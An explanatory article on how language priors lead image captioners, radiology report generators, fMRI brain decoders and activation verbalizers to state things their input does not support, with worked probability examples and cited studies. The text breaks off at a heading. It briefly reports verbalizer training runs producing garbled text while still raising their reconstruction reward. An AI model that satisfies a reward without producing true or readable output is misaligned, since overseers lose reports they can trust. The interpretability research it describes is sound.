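# Language priors overriding evidence in systems that describe images, scans, brain signals and model activations

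## Four systems that put a signal into words

A *describer* is a trained system that takes an input other than language, called the *signal*, and writes text about it. Image captioners do this for photographs, radiology report generators for X-rays, and brain-to-text decoders for recordings of brain activity. A newer kind, the activation verbalizer, describes a language model's internal state, which consists of long lists of numbers.

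A describer can write only because it has learned what texts of its kind usually contain. Its *language prior* is the probability it would give each possible description if it had no information about the particular signal. The prior is useful because it supplies grammar and fills small gaps sensibly. It becomes a problem when a description follows the usual pattern at a point where the signal departs from that pattern or holds no information either way. Readers can't tell from the text that this has happened, because a sentence based on the prior reads just as well as one based on the signal.

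The errors are similar across fields. A captioner given a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard may mention a computer mouse that is not there. A report generator given a single chest X-ray may write that the lungs are unchanged since the previous examination, although it received no previous examination. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes a volunteer who heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" while lying in a scanner. The decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", which keeps the gist but changes "I" to "she" and adds a claim about learning to drive. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a verbalizer of that name, which describes a language model's internal state in words. In one example, the model had read the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs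 a carrot. The verbalizer's description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, although they do not appear in it.

How easily a reader can catch such an error depends on the signal. Anyone can check a description of the desk by looking at it, but checking a description of the X-ray takes a radiologist. Nobody can read a sentence off a brain scan, but the researchers know which story they played and can compare the output with it. For a language model's internal state, researchers have the text the model was processing, which is only an indirect guide to what the numbers encode.

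### Captioners and vision-language models

Older image captioners have two parts. An image encoder, a neural network already trained to recognise objects, turns the photograph into lists of numbers called features. A text decoder then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step, it uses the features and the words written so far to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, then picks a likely one and adds it to the caption.

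The training material is a large set of photographs with captions that people wrote for them. For each pair, training adjusts the network so as to reduce this quantity:

loss = − Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, signal)

Here wⱼ is the j-th word of the human caption, and the loss is small when the network gives each correct word a high probability. The network predicts each word from both the earlier words and the signal, and the loss is the same whichever of them made the word predictable. For example, the network can predict "surfboard" after "a man riding a wave on a" without using the photograph.

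A vision-language model, the captioner's successor, keeps this layout but replaces the small text decoder with a large language model. Some designs convert the image features into vectors that occupy positions in the model's prompt, as words do. Others add cross-attention layers that let the language model use the image features while it writes. Developers then train the combined model on pictures with text and on questions with answers, so that it can write a paragraph or answer a question, whereas the older captioner wrote one sentence. Its language prior comes from a vast body of text, most of which had no picture attached, rather than mostly from captions. Its descriptions are also longer, so they contain more claims that the picture has to support.

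### Radiology report generators

A report generator uses the same architecture but trains on a narrower set of data, X-rays from hospital archives, usually of the chest, paired with the reports that radiologists dictated in their routine work. It learns to produce the report from the image, word by word, with the loss given above.

These reports are formulaic. Many examinations show little or nothing wrong, and a phrase like "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" (no fluid and no free air around the lungs) recurs almost word for word from one patient to the next. The medically useful part is often short. An eighty-word report may describe its one unusual finding in six words, so a generator that fills in the other seventy-four with stock phrases can match the radiologist's text quite well and still miss the finding that the examination was done to look for.

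### Brain-to-text decoders

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of neurons indirectly, by recording the changes in blood flow and blood oxygen that follow it in each of roughly 100,000 small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Alexander Huth of the University of Texas at Austin, who co-led the study behind the driver's-license example, calls this measure "a noisy, sluggish proxy for neural activity" in Physics World's *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. After a brief burst of neural activity, the fMRI response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

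English speakers produce more than two words a second, and the scanner in these experiments takes one image about every two seconds, so four or more words go by between images. Since the response to each word lasts about ten seconds, the responses to neighbouring words also overlap, and more than 20 words can affect a single image. "We always see words mashed together", as Huth puts it. Many different sentences would leave nearly the same recording, so choosing among them requires information from outside the recording. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Open-vocabulary Auditory Neural Decoding Using fMRI-prompted LLM*, describe this as an ill-posed inverse problem and deliberately use a language model to make up for the missing detail. Unlike in the other fields, the language prior in brain decoding is an acknowledged part of the design.

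There are two ways to build such a decoder. In a search decoder, the language model and the brain data stay apart until the end. Huth, Jerry Tang and their colleagues used this design to decode whole stories in 2023. They recorded each volunteer listening to 16 hours of narrated stories and fitted an *encoding model*, which runs from text to brain: given a passage, it predicts the response at each voxel. To decode a new recording, a language model proposes likely next words, the encoding model predicts the brain response that each candidate text would cause, and the decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted response lies closest to the real one. Several candidates survive each step, a procedure called beam search. *fMRI2GES* (2025), which describes a system for reconstructing the gestures that accompany speech and decodes text from fMRI on the way, writes the principle as Bayes' theorem:

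p(text | recording) ∝ p(text) × p(recording | text)

The factor p(text) is the language prior, which a language model computes without any brain data. The factor p(recording | text) measures how well a candidate text accounts for the recording. If many candidates account for it about equally well, the prior determines which one is most probable.

In a replication, *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) kept the same encoding model and changed only the language model that proposes words, from GPT-1 to the larger GPT-2 medium. The average score over three test stories rose from 0.140 to 0.144 on METEOR, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the true text that also credits synonyms. The score rose on two stories and fell on the third. The difference is small and based on only three stories, but it came from changing the language prior without changing how the system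 reads the brain.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) instead searches in a language model's semantic feature space. Volunteers watched videos, and linear models translated their brain activity into the features that the language model computes for captions of those videos. A program then revised a candidate description, replacing and inserting words, until its features matched those decoded from the brain activity.

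A direct decoder feeds the recording into a language model, much as a vision-language model does with a picture. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a neural network turns a stretch of fMRI into a "prompt", a row of vectors that takes the place of the preceding words, and GPT-2 continues from there. The training loss is the same as a captioner's, with a brain recording as the signal. A second network makes a prompt from the true text, and training pulls the brain prompt towards it. Suvakovic and colleagues based their direct decoder on OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model. Their decoder averages the voxels into 2,000 groups, compresses the result and passes it through cross-attention layers into Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose own weights they did not change. It produces one word for each two-second window, using the scan and a few preceding words. Yin, Ye and Li (2024), in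 *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data*, mention other variants, including one that treats fMRI as a foreign language to translate and one that puts brain vectors beside word vectors in the prompt of Llama 2.

A search decoder keeps the prior and the fit to the recording as separate numbers, so a researcher judging the output can inspect each one. A direct decoder gives only a single probability for each word, so the two influences can't be inspected separately, and it may have learned to use only one of them. The direct decoder of Suvakovic and colleagues, for example, scored about the same with its scans blanked out.

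Neither design produces a transcript. The University of Texas at Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* reports that when a decoder is trained on the person whose brain activity it reads, about half of its output closely matches the intended meaning. Yin and colleagues compared five decoders, including both search and direct designs, using BLEU-4, a score that depends on matching runs of up to four words. None reached 2 out of 100.

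### Activation verbalizers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and updates that vector at every layer. The last layer's output gives probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Each position can draw on all earlier ones, so the activation at the end of a page may carry information about the whole page.

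It may also carry information that is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied the couplet about the carrot, which the model Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish with the word "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The verbalizer had picked up something the model was going to use, although the same kind of description had also contained the invented white jacket.

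The *target model* is the model whose activations are being described. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes one of these activations as input and describes it or answers questions about it. The methods differ mainly in how much the verbalizer is trained and on what.

**Patchscopes and SelfIE** use no training. A researcher runs the target model on some text and copies the activation at the last token. The researcher then gives a verbalizer, often the same model, a prompt with a placeholder, such as an unfinished sentence like "The name of the city is". While the verbalizer processes the prompt, the copied activation replaces the verbalizer's own vector at the placeholder, and the verbalizer continues as if the placeholder meant whatever the activation encodes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*,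 note that this works without training only if the target and the verbalizer are the same model; otherwise someone has to fit a map from the target's vectors to the verbalizer's. They also describe the usual way of scoring Patchscopes, which is lenient. The researcher inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts a success if any output contains the correct answer, so a model with 32 layers has 32 attempts.

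**LatentQA** (Pan et al., 2024) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training data are synthetic conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation instead of the text, along with a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction. It receives the activations of all the tokens at one layer, whereas Patchscopes receives a single vector.

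**Activation oracles** extend this recipe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, from the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- a prediction task, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after them

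An oracle's prompt names the layer, gives one placeholder for each activation and ends with the question. At each placeholder the activation v joins the vector h that is already there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers end up a comparable size.

A question-answering verbalizer can produce a plausible answer with little help from the activation in two ways. First, it can use the question as a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an oracle asked whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker can give a reasonable reply from the wording alone. Karvonen and colleagues concede that nothing in the training teaches an oracle to express uncertainty, and that it often answers when its confidence is low. Second, it can draw on general knowledge. Li and colleagues give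 a hypothetical case in which the activation concerns a person named Alice and the question is where she comes from. The verbalizer may recover the name from the activation and then supply the country from what it learned about Alice in its own training, which may not match what the target model encodes.

**Natural language autoencoders** (NLAs) describe an activation without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, usually a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If the text leaves out what was in the activation, the reconstruction will be poor, so reconstruction quality provides a training signal even though nobody knows the correct description.

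Both models start as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that the activations come from. They train badly from this starting point, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Both therefore get a warm start, using lists written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most likely be using there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list when given the activation from the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation when given the list. Opus sees only the text, so its lists are informed guesses about what the activation holds, and the paper acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer keeps their style, short paragraphs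 under bold headings, through all later training.

Reinforcement learning then takes over. For each activation h the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each description z earns a reward that rises as the reconstruction gets closer:

reward = − ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Training makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely and also fits the reconstructor to the new descriptions. A further penalty helps keep the text readable. Without the warm start, some early runs began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. This could happen because the reward depends only on the vectors, not on whether the text is readable or true.

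The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and h̄ is the average activation over the whole collection. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average, not that 70 per cent of the claims are true.

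### True or false, read or not read

A description can contain several claims, and even claims in the same sentence can have different origins. A *hallucination*, often called a *confabulation* in work on verbalizers, is a claim that the signal does not support. A *prior-driven claim* is one that the describer would have made without reading the signal. *Instance-specific content* is the part of a description that is true of this signal but would differ for another signal of the same kind. For example, the statement that a chest X-ray shows a chest has no instance-specific content because it is true of every chest X-ray.

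People often treat "hallucination" and "prior-driven claim" as the same thing. A report generator shows why they are not.

| | Read from the X-ray | Not read from the X-ray (prior-driven) |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | There is fluid at the base of the left lung, and the generator reports it because the image shows it. | The generator writes that the heart is of normal size, as it does for almost every patient, and this heart happens to be normal. |
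| **False** | A fold of skin casts a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, and the generator reports a collapsed lung. | The generator writes that there is no fluid around the lungs, as it usually does, and this patient has fluid. |

The generator falsely reported a collapsed lung because of the skin fold in the image, even though the language prior favoured reporting none, since collapsed lungs are uncommon. A better image encoder might fix this error, but weakening the prior would not and could make it more frequent.

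The problem is harder to notice when the heart is normal, because the claim is correct and a radiologist who compares the report with the image will pass it. But the generator would have written the same sentence about an enlarged heart, so the sentence carries no information about this one. No one can detect this from a single report, because a generator that does measure the heart would describe a normal one in exactly the same words. Detecting it requires comparing reports on several images to see whether the sentence changes when the heart does.

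Real claims often don't fit into a single column. In the driver's-license example, the subject of driving and the "not yet" almost certainly came from the recording, since a language model would be unlikely to produce text about driving lessons without it. The "she" may have come from the prior or from a recording too blurred to distinguish "I" from "she", and most likely came from both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar mixture from an NLA that described an activation taken from a text about Korean historical records. According to the description, the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a title that fits the subject but did not appear in the text.

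In the table, "true" means true of the signal. A report may mention an operation that the patient had but that left no trace on the X-ray, and the X-ray doesn't support that claim. This distinction is harder to apply to activations, because the usual check on a verbalizer compares its claims with the text that the target model was reading. An activation may have lost part of that text, and it may contain information the text never stated, as with the planned rhyme. The check can therefore accept a claim that is false of the activation or reject one that is true of it.

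## Why a trained describer falls back on what is usual

The formula behind search decoders for brain recordings holds for any describer:

p(text | signal) ∝ p(text) × p(signal | text)

The probability a describer should give a text, once it has the signal, depends on the language prior and the likelihood. The prior, p(text), is how probable the text is before the signal is seen. The *likelihood*, p(signal | text), is how probable the signal would be if the text were true of it. Most describers never compute the two separately, but the training loss pushes them towards the product. The average loss is smallest when the probability a describer gives each text equals the share of such signals that come with that text. By Bayes' theorem, that share is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

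Suppose a scanner fault fills a brain recording with noise while the volunteer listens to a story. The noise is equally probable whatever the story was, so the likelihood is the same for every text and cancels out:

p(text | signal) = p(text)

The best possible decoder, with unlimited training data, would therefore produce an ordinary piece of story. This is correct as a forecast of what the volunteer heard, and any other set of probabilities would raise the average loss. But readers take the output as a report of the recording, which misleads them because none of it came from the recording. More training of the same kind would not help. The decoder could learn to write "I can't tell" only if its training texts included such responses, and transcripts of stories don't include them.

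Natural language autoencoders switch from this loss to a reconstruction reward after their warm start, but the prior still determines details that the reward does not constrain. If an invented detail hardly changes the reconstructed vector, training does little to remove it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the reconstructor returns a single vector, although one description may fit a range of activations. Two descriptions can therefore earn the same reward when their ranges differ but have the same average.

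### The arithmetic of a fork

Odds make it easier to see how much evidence a describer needs. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies them:

odds after = odds before × p(signal | claim true) / p(signal | claim false)

Suppose 70 per cent of photographs of laid tables contain a fork. Before looking at a photograph, the odds of a fork are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. In one photograph, a napkin covers most of the place where the fork would lie, and what is visible is half as likely if there is a fork as if there is not. The odds fall to 1.17, a probability of 0.54. A captioner that writes the more likely option therefore mentions a fork, even though the visible evidence made one less likely. In another photograph, more of the cloth is visible and bare, which cuts the odds to a fifth of 2.33, or 0.47. The probability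 of a fork is then 0.32, so the captioner leaves it out.

The same arithmetic produces omissions when a finding is rare. If 10 per cent of patients have a finding, the odds before looking at the X-ray are 1 to 9. An X-ray that triples those odds raises the probability to 25 per cent, so a report generator that picks the likelier option writes that the finding is absent, even though the X-ray is evidence for it. The generator would report the finding only if the evidence multiplied the odds more than ninefold.

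These calculations assume that the prior matches the patients being examined. Suppose the generator moves to a ward where 40 per cent have the finding. The same X-ray now justifies a probability of 67 per cent, but the generator still computes 25 per cent because it learned its prior elsewhere. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) analyses this kind of mismatch between the texts a model was trained on and those it is used on. It also notes that a model may favour common texts more than its training data justify.

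Real models follow the formula roughly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four vision-language models a question together with an image and a written passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage about a grey one. They blurred the image and replaced words in the passage, in steps. They recorded how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other when it had only the question, when it had the passage or the image as well, and when it had both. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so they fitted:

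log-odds with both = prior + a × (evidence from passage) + b × (evidence from image)

A perfect Bayesian would have a = b = 1. With fitted weights, the formula explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variance in three models and 69 per cent in the fourth, on examples and combinations of damage not used in the fitting. Fitting a separate weight for the prior gave a value close to 1 in three models, as Bayes' theorem requires, and between 0.53 and 0.66 in the other. The experiment compared two given answers, which is simpler than writing a description, and it did not vary the prior independently.

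Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the strength of the prior by asking the question without the picture. In ten of eleven open models, a clearer picture and a weaker prior each raised the odds of the answer that the picture supports, and the two effects added up in log-odds. Together they explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between cases. One likely reason they explained so little is that a blur setting is the same for every picture, however hard its contents are to recognise, whereas Barua and colleagues measured the evidence in each image separately. A blurred picture and a strong prior make an error more likely, but they don't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

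### From a probability to a sentence

A describer can write "a table with a fork" whether the probability of a fork is 0.54 or 0.99. How it chooses its words determines whether that difference shows in its descriptions.

If a hundred patients each have a 25 per cent chance of a finding, a generator that always takes the likelier option reports it in none of them, so it misses the roughly 25 who have it. A generator that samples, choosing each option in proportion to its probability, reports the finding in about 25 patients. But it picks them without further evidence, so only about six of them have it. About 19 patients get a false alarm and another 19 or so get a false denial, which makes about 38 errors instead of 25. Sampling gives the right frequency over many reports, but always taking the likelier option makes fewer mistakes in individual ones. It does so while exaggerating the prior,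 because it reports the finding as absent in all hundred patients when it is absent in only about 75.

Choosing the likeliest word at each step also does not always produce the likeliest text, because a likely first word can lead to a less likely sentence. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several candidate texts at each step. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that keeping five candidates generally lowered the share of captions that named an absent object, except in captioners given extra training to make their captions more like human ones. In one of these, the share rose from 10.8 per cent with one candidate to 12.2 per cent with five.

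### Words already written

Each word a describer writes becomes input for the next, so the odds change as the text grows. In the photograph with the bare cloth, the probability of a fork was 0.32 and the captioner left it out. Suppose instead that the caption already reads "a plate with a knife and a", and that "fork" comes next in 95 per cent of human captions that begin this way. Before the captioner takes the image into account, the odds of "fork" are 19 to 1. If the evidence in the image reduces them to a fifth, they are still 3.8 to 1, a probability of 0.79, and the captioner writes "fork".

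During training, the captioner could reasonably infer a fork from the words "a knife and a", because a person looking at the photograph had written them. When the captioner writes those words itself, they add no new information about the photograph, yet they still make "fork" more likely, as if a person who had seen the photograph had written them. If the captioner guessed the knife, the fork is based partly on that guess.

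Rohrbach and colleagues found signs of this in captions averaging nine words, where the false object was, on average, the sixth word. "Sitting" often preceded a false dining table, and "kitchen" a false sink. To test this directly, they compared one captioner with a version of it that could not name objects absent from the photograph. The two wrote the same caption until the original named a false object, and after that point their words differed 47.3 per cent of the time. Some of the differences were further errors, as when a false cat led to a false chair.

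Vision-language models also make more errors towards the end of longer descriptions. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 16,000 descriptions that people had checked, reported in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. The pattern alone is weak evidence that a model's earlier text causes the later errors, since a description may begin with the large, obvious objects and leave the difficult ones for last. In a second experiment, they had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, then showed it each image again and asked whether the objects it had mentioned were there. It answered no about 10 per cent of the time, and the results from object detectors tended to match those answers rather than the descriptions. The model could often give a better answer from the same image when it did not have to continue its own text, though part of the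 improvement may come from its training, which included many short questions of this kind.

### Absent, unread or outweighed

A describer can end up with the usual claim for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **The information is absent from the signal.** An fMRI response that blurs some twenty words together does not settle which words they were. Only a better recording would help.
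- **The describer does not read it.** The X-ray shows a thin fracture line, but the image encoder produces nearly the same features with and without the line. The remedy is a better encoder.
- **The describer reads it, but the prior outweighs it.** The features distinguish a blue banana from a yellow one, and the model still answers "yellow". A better encoder may change little, because the fault lies in how the rest of the model uses the features.

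Whether a detail counts as absent or as present but unread depends on where we take the signal to begin. Some vision-language models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels before the encoder receives it. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size picture, the blur had little effect on these models, because shrinking had removed most of the difference between the sharp and blurred versions. The same range of blur had a clear effect when applied after shrinking. Someone who checks a caption against the original photograph may therefore blame the encoder for missing a detail that never reached it.

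### Do errors agree with the image or with the language?

The wording of a false claim does not reveal its cause, so Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioner's errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. The image model was a classifier that used the same visual features as the captioner and gave a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The *image consistency* of an error is the probability that this model gave to the falsely named object. The language model was trained only on captions and ranked possible next words. The *language consistency* of an error is 1 divided by the rank of the word that the captioner wrote, which gives 1 for the top-ranked word and 0.5 for the second.

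In one example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph without a fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so it gave little support for "fork". The language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, followed by "spoon" and "bowl", which gives the error a language consistency of 1.

They applied both scores to five versions of one captioner, each with fewer visual components than the last. The full version named an absent object in 10.8 per cent of its captions. This rose to 14.2 per cent without attention, the mechanism that focuses on regions of the picture, and to between 23.6 and 25.7 per cent in the three versions that also lacked a spatial map of the picture. The more often a version named absent objects, the more its errors tended to agree with the language model rather than the image model. On a harder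 test, with combinations of objects that had not occurred together in training, image consistency was lower and language consistency was about the same across all five versions. The simplest version's errors agreed more with the language model early in training and more with the image model towards the end, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

The pattern fits the odds calculation, since weaker visual evidence leaves more to the prior. But the comparison covers only five related captioners, and the two simpler models do not cleanly separate the causes. The image model also learned which objects occur together, so it may predict a fork from a plate. The language model was given words the captioner had written while using the photograph, so those words may carry visual information. High language consistency is also compatible with two explanations: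 the captioner did not read the visual signal, or it did and the prior outweighed it.

Later work on vision-language models has tried to separate those two. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, compared LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities with and without the image, on yes-or-no questions about objects. The difference, on a scale where 0 means identical, averaged 0.28 for correct answers and 0.11 for wrong ones. The image thus changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong, which supports Rohrbach and colleagues. To rule out a failure of the encoder, they tested it alone on the questions LLaVA had got wrong, and it was right on 83 per cent. But the precision and recall they report (83.7 and 98.3 per cent) imply that the object was present in about 82 per cent of these cases, so answering "present" every time would have scored nearly as well. Where the object was absent, the encoder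 was right only about 15 per cent of the time.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that the encoder matters more than such accounts allow, especially for short answers, where there is little earlier text to mislead the model. On a similar set of questions, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a stronger one raised accuracy from 84.2 to 86.4 per cent. A weaker encoder, added noise and lower resolution each reduced it, to between 73.9 and 82.2 per cent. Some errors therefore start in the encoder, but most remained with the stronger one.

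The evidence that the usual answer outweighs what a model has encoded from the picture comes mainly from studies of the models' internals. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten models pictures such as one of a blue banana. Simple classifiers could recover the true colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often models that answer questions about colour, material and shape wrongly have nevertheless encoded the necessary information. Their classifiers found it in 84.4 per cent of one model's errors and 70.0 per cent of another's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent after allowing for mistakes by the classifiers. Making the model attend more to the object corrected 25.2 per cent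 of the errors where the information was present and 12 per cent of the others. However, the usual answer may not have outweighed the information in all these errors. The later layers may have failed to pick it up, and some of the wrong answers may not have been the usual ones.

More direct evidence comes from switching off parts of a model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) changed 68 to 96 per cent of answers that followed the prior, but at most 7.5 per cent of those that followed the image. Removing the prior's influence could not have restored the image's content so often if the model had never read it. Vankadaru and DuTell instead amplified the heads that carry evidence from the image, which overturned only 12 to 33 per cent of the answers that followed the prior.

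The prior does not usually override the evidence. With undamaged pictures, the models Vankadaru and DuTell tested gave the answer that the picture supported in 64 to 82 per cent of conflicts, and *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) also found that altered images often override what a model has learned to expect. Models that recognise objects about equally well can still differ greatly in how easily text overrides the image. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored recognition and resistance to text separately, from 0 to 100. They enlarged the object in some trials and, in others, added a misleading sentence to the question, such as "I am certain there is no object in the image". The older model InstructBLIP-7B scored 89 for recognising the enlarged object and 8 for resisting the sentence, while GPT-5.2 scored 88 and 85. However, such a sentence tests suggestibility more than the language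 prior.

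## Training texts that say more than the signal shows

Describers also learn to invent details from training texts that contain no mistakes. The person who wrote a text may have included facts that the signal does not contain. A describer that receives only the signal can't read those facts from it, so it learns to make such statements about as often as they appear in its training texts. Developers can check for this fault before training by taking a sample of signals with their texts and asking, for each sentence, whether someone given only that signal could have written it.

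### Comparisons with an X-ray the generator never received

Radiologists usually have a patient's earlier X-rays to compare with the new one, and much of what they report is comparison, such as that the fluid has decreased or the heart is the same size as before. Many report generators train on one examination at a time, so their training text includes these comparisons but their input lacks the earlier X-rays that justified them.

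*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) looked for comparisons with earlier images in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports. About 76 per cent of the reports contained at least one of 18 keywords, such as "unchanged", "prior" or "stable". This overstates the number of comparisons, because the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". *STRIVE* (2026) looked for statements about whether something had changed in reports on patients with two visits, and found them in 55.0 per cent of the training reports. In the test reports, about two thirds of these statements described something as stable. A generator that invents a comparison is therefore most likely to write that nothing has changed.

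A report generator can partly predict from an image whether the report will include a comparison with an earlier one. Tubes and wires suggest a hospital patient who has probably had earlier X-rays, which makes a comparison more likely. But one image can't show whether the fluid around a lung has increased or decreased. An invented comparison can also replace useful information. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" leaves open whether the heart is enlarged.

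Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found that 43.0 per cent of the reports from their generator, RadTex, referred to an earlier examination, although it had no access to any. They then removed every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model. References to earlier examinations fell by 99.8 per cent. A score for reporting the right conditions fell by 4.0 per cent, probably because many of the deleted sentences also contained a finding. The image encoder did not get worse. A classifier built on its features scored 79.3 with the sentences removed and 78.7 with them left in, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

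The 99.8 per cent figure covers only the wording that the filter looked for, because Quigley and colleagues used the same program to remove the sentences and to count the references. Their paper includes a sample report from the final model, which was trained without those sentences. The report still implies an earlier image, because it describes the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion.

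### Rewriting the reports

Rewriting a sentence can remove the comparison and keep the finding. For example, "large bilateral pleural effusions but decreased since previous" becomes "large bilateral pleural effusions". Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two automatic methods. In one, a small model flagged sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a small model marked each word to keep or remove. The word-by-word method agreed better with the hand edits, scoring 0.84 against 0.56 on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary deletions. It was also cheaper, since sending the whole collection to GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $92,000, or $16,560 with the flagging step.

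Running the word-by-word method on every report cut the number of keywords by 68 per cent, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords are harmless, like the one in "degenerative changes". The method also left fragments, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", from a sentence that had ended in "are unchanged". "Heart size is stable" is harder to correct because it contains only a comparison. The experts who prepared the test reports had to replace such sentences with a description of the heart's present state. A program that reads only the report can't do this, because the report doesn't give that state.

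Ramesh and colleagues then retrained an existing generator on the cleaned collection. The generator selects the best-matching report or sentences from a library. When it selected whole reports, their similarity to the test reports rose slightly, from 0.208 to 0.216. The experts had removed comparisons from the test reports too, so a generator that made fewer comparisons would score higher even if it interpreted the images no better.

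Banerjee and colleagues started with a report generator that had already learned to make comparisons with earlier examinations. They had GPT-4 label each line of 19,806 training reports and edit the reports. It kept lines that didn't depend on an earlier examination, rewrote those that partly did and removed those that entirely did. Further training on the edited reports only reduced the number of lines referring to earlier examinations from 1.34 to 1.28 per report. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't stop the generator from making these references.

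Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the generator wrote about as many references as its new training texts contained. GPT-4 removed only about 60 per cent of the references, often deleting one comparison from a line and leaving another, such as "increased opacity". The edited reports still contained 23,169 lines with a reference, or 1.17 per report. Quigley and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could find, trained from the start, and got a very different result.

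Banerjee and colleagues had more success with preference training, which raises the probability of the edited report relative to the original. It cut the number of lines referring to earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, to between 0.28 and 0.42 per report. Incomplete editing matters less here because the training acts on the difference between the two versions, which is mostly comparisons. The effect on clinical errors depended on how they weighted the lines. Expert readers found a clinically significant error in 85 per cent of 33 reports from the model with the fewest references, compared with 64 per cent for both the original generator and the model trained with the standard weighting.

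Other remedies don't change the generator's training. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) describes a vector computed from pairs of reports. Adding this vector to the generator's internal states as it writes makes comparison words less likely. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) tests whether invented comparisons show up as uncertainty when a generator writes ten reports for the same image. The generator may repeat a habitual comparison in all ten reports, and this check would then miss it.

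### Supplying the earlier X-ray

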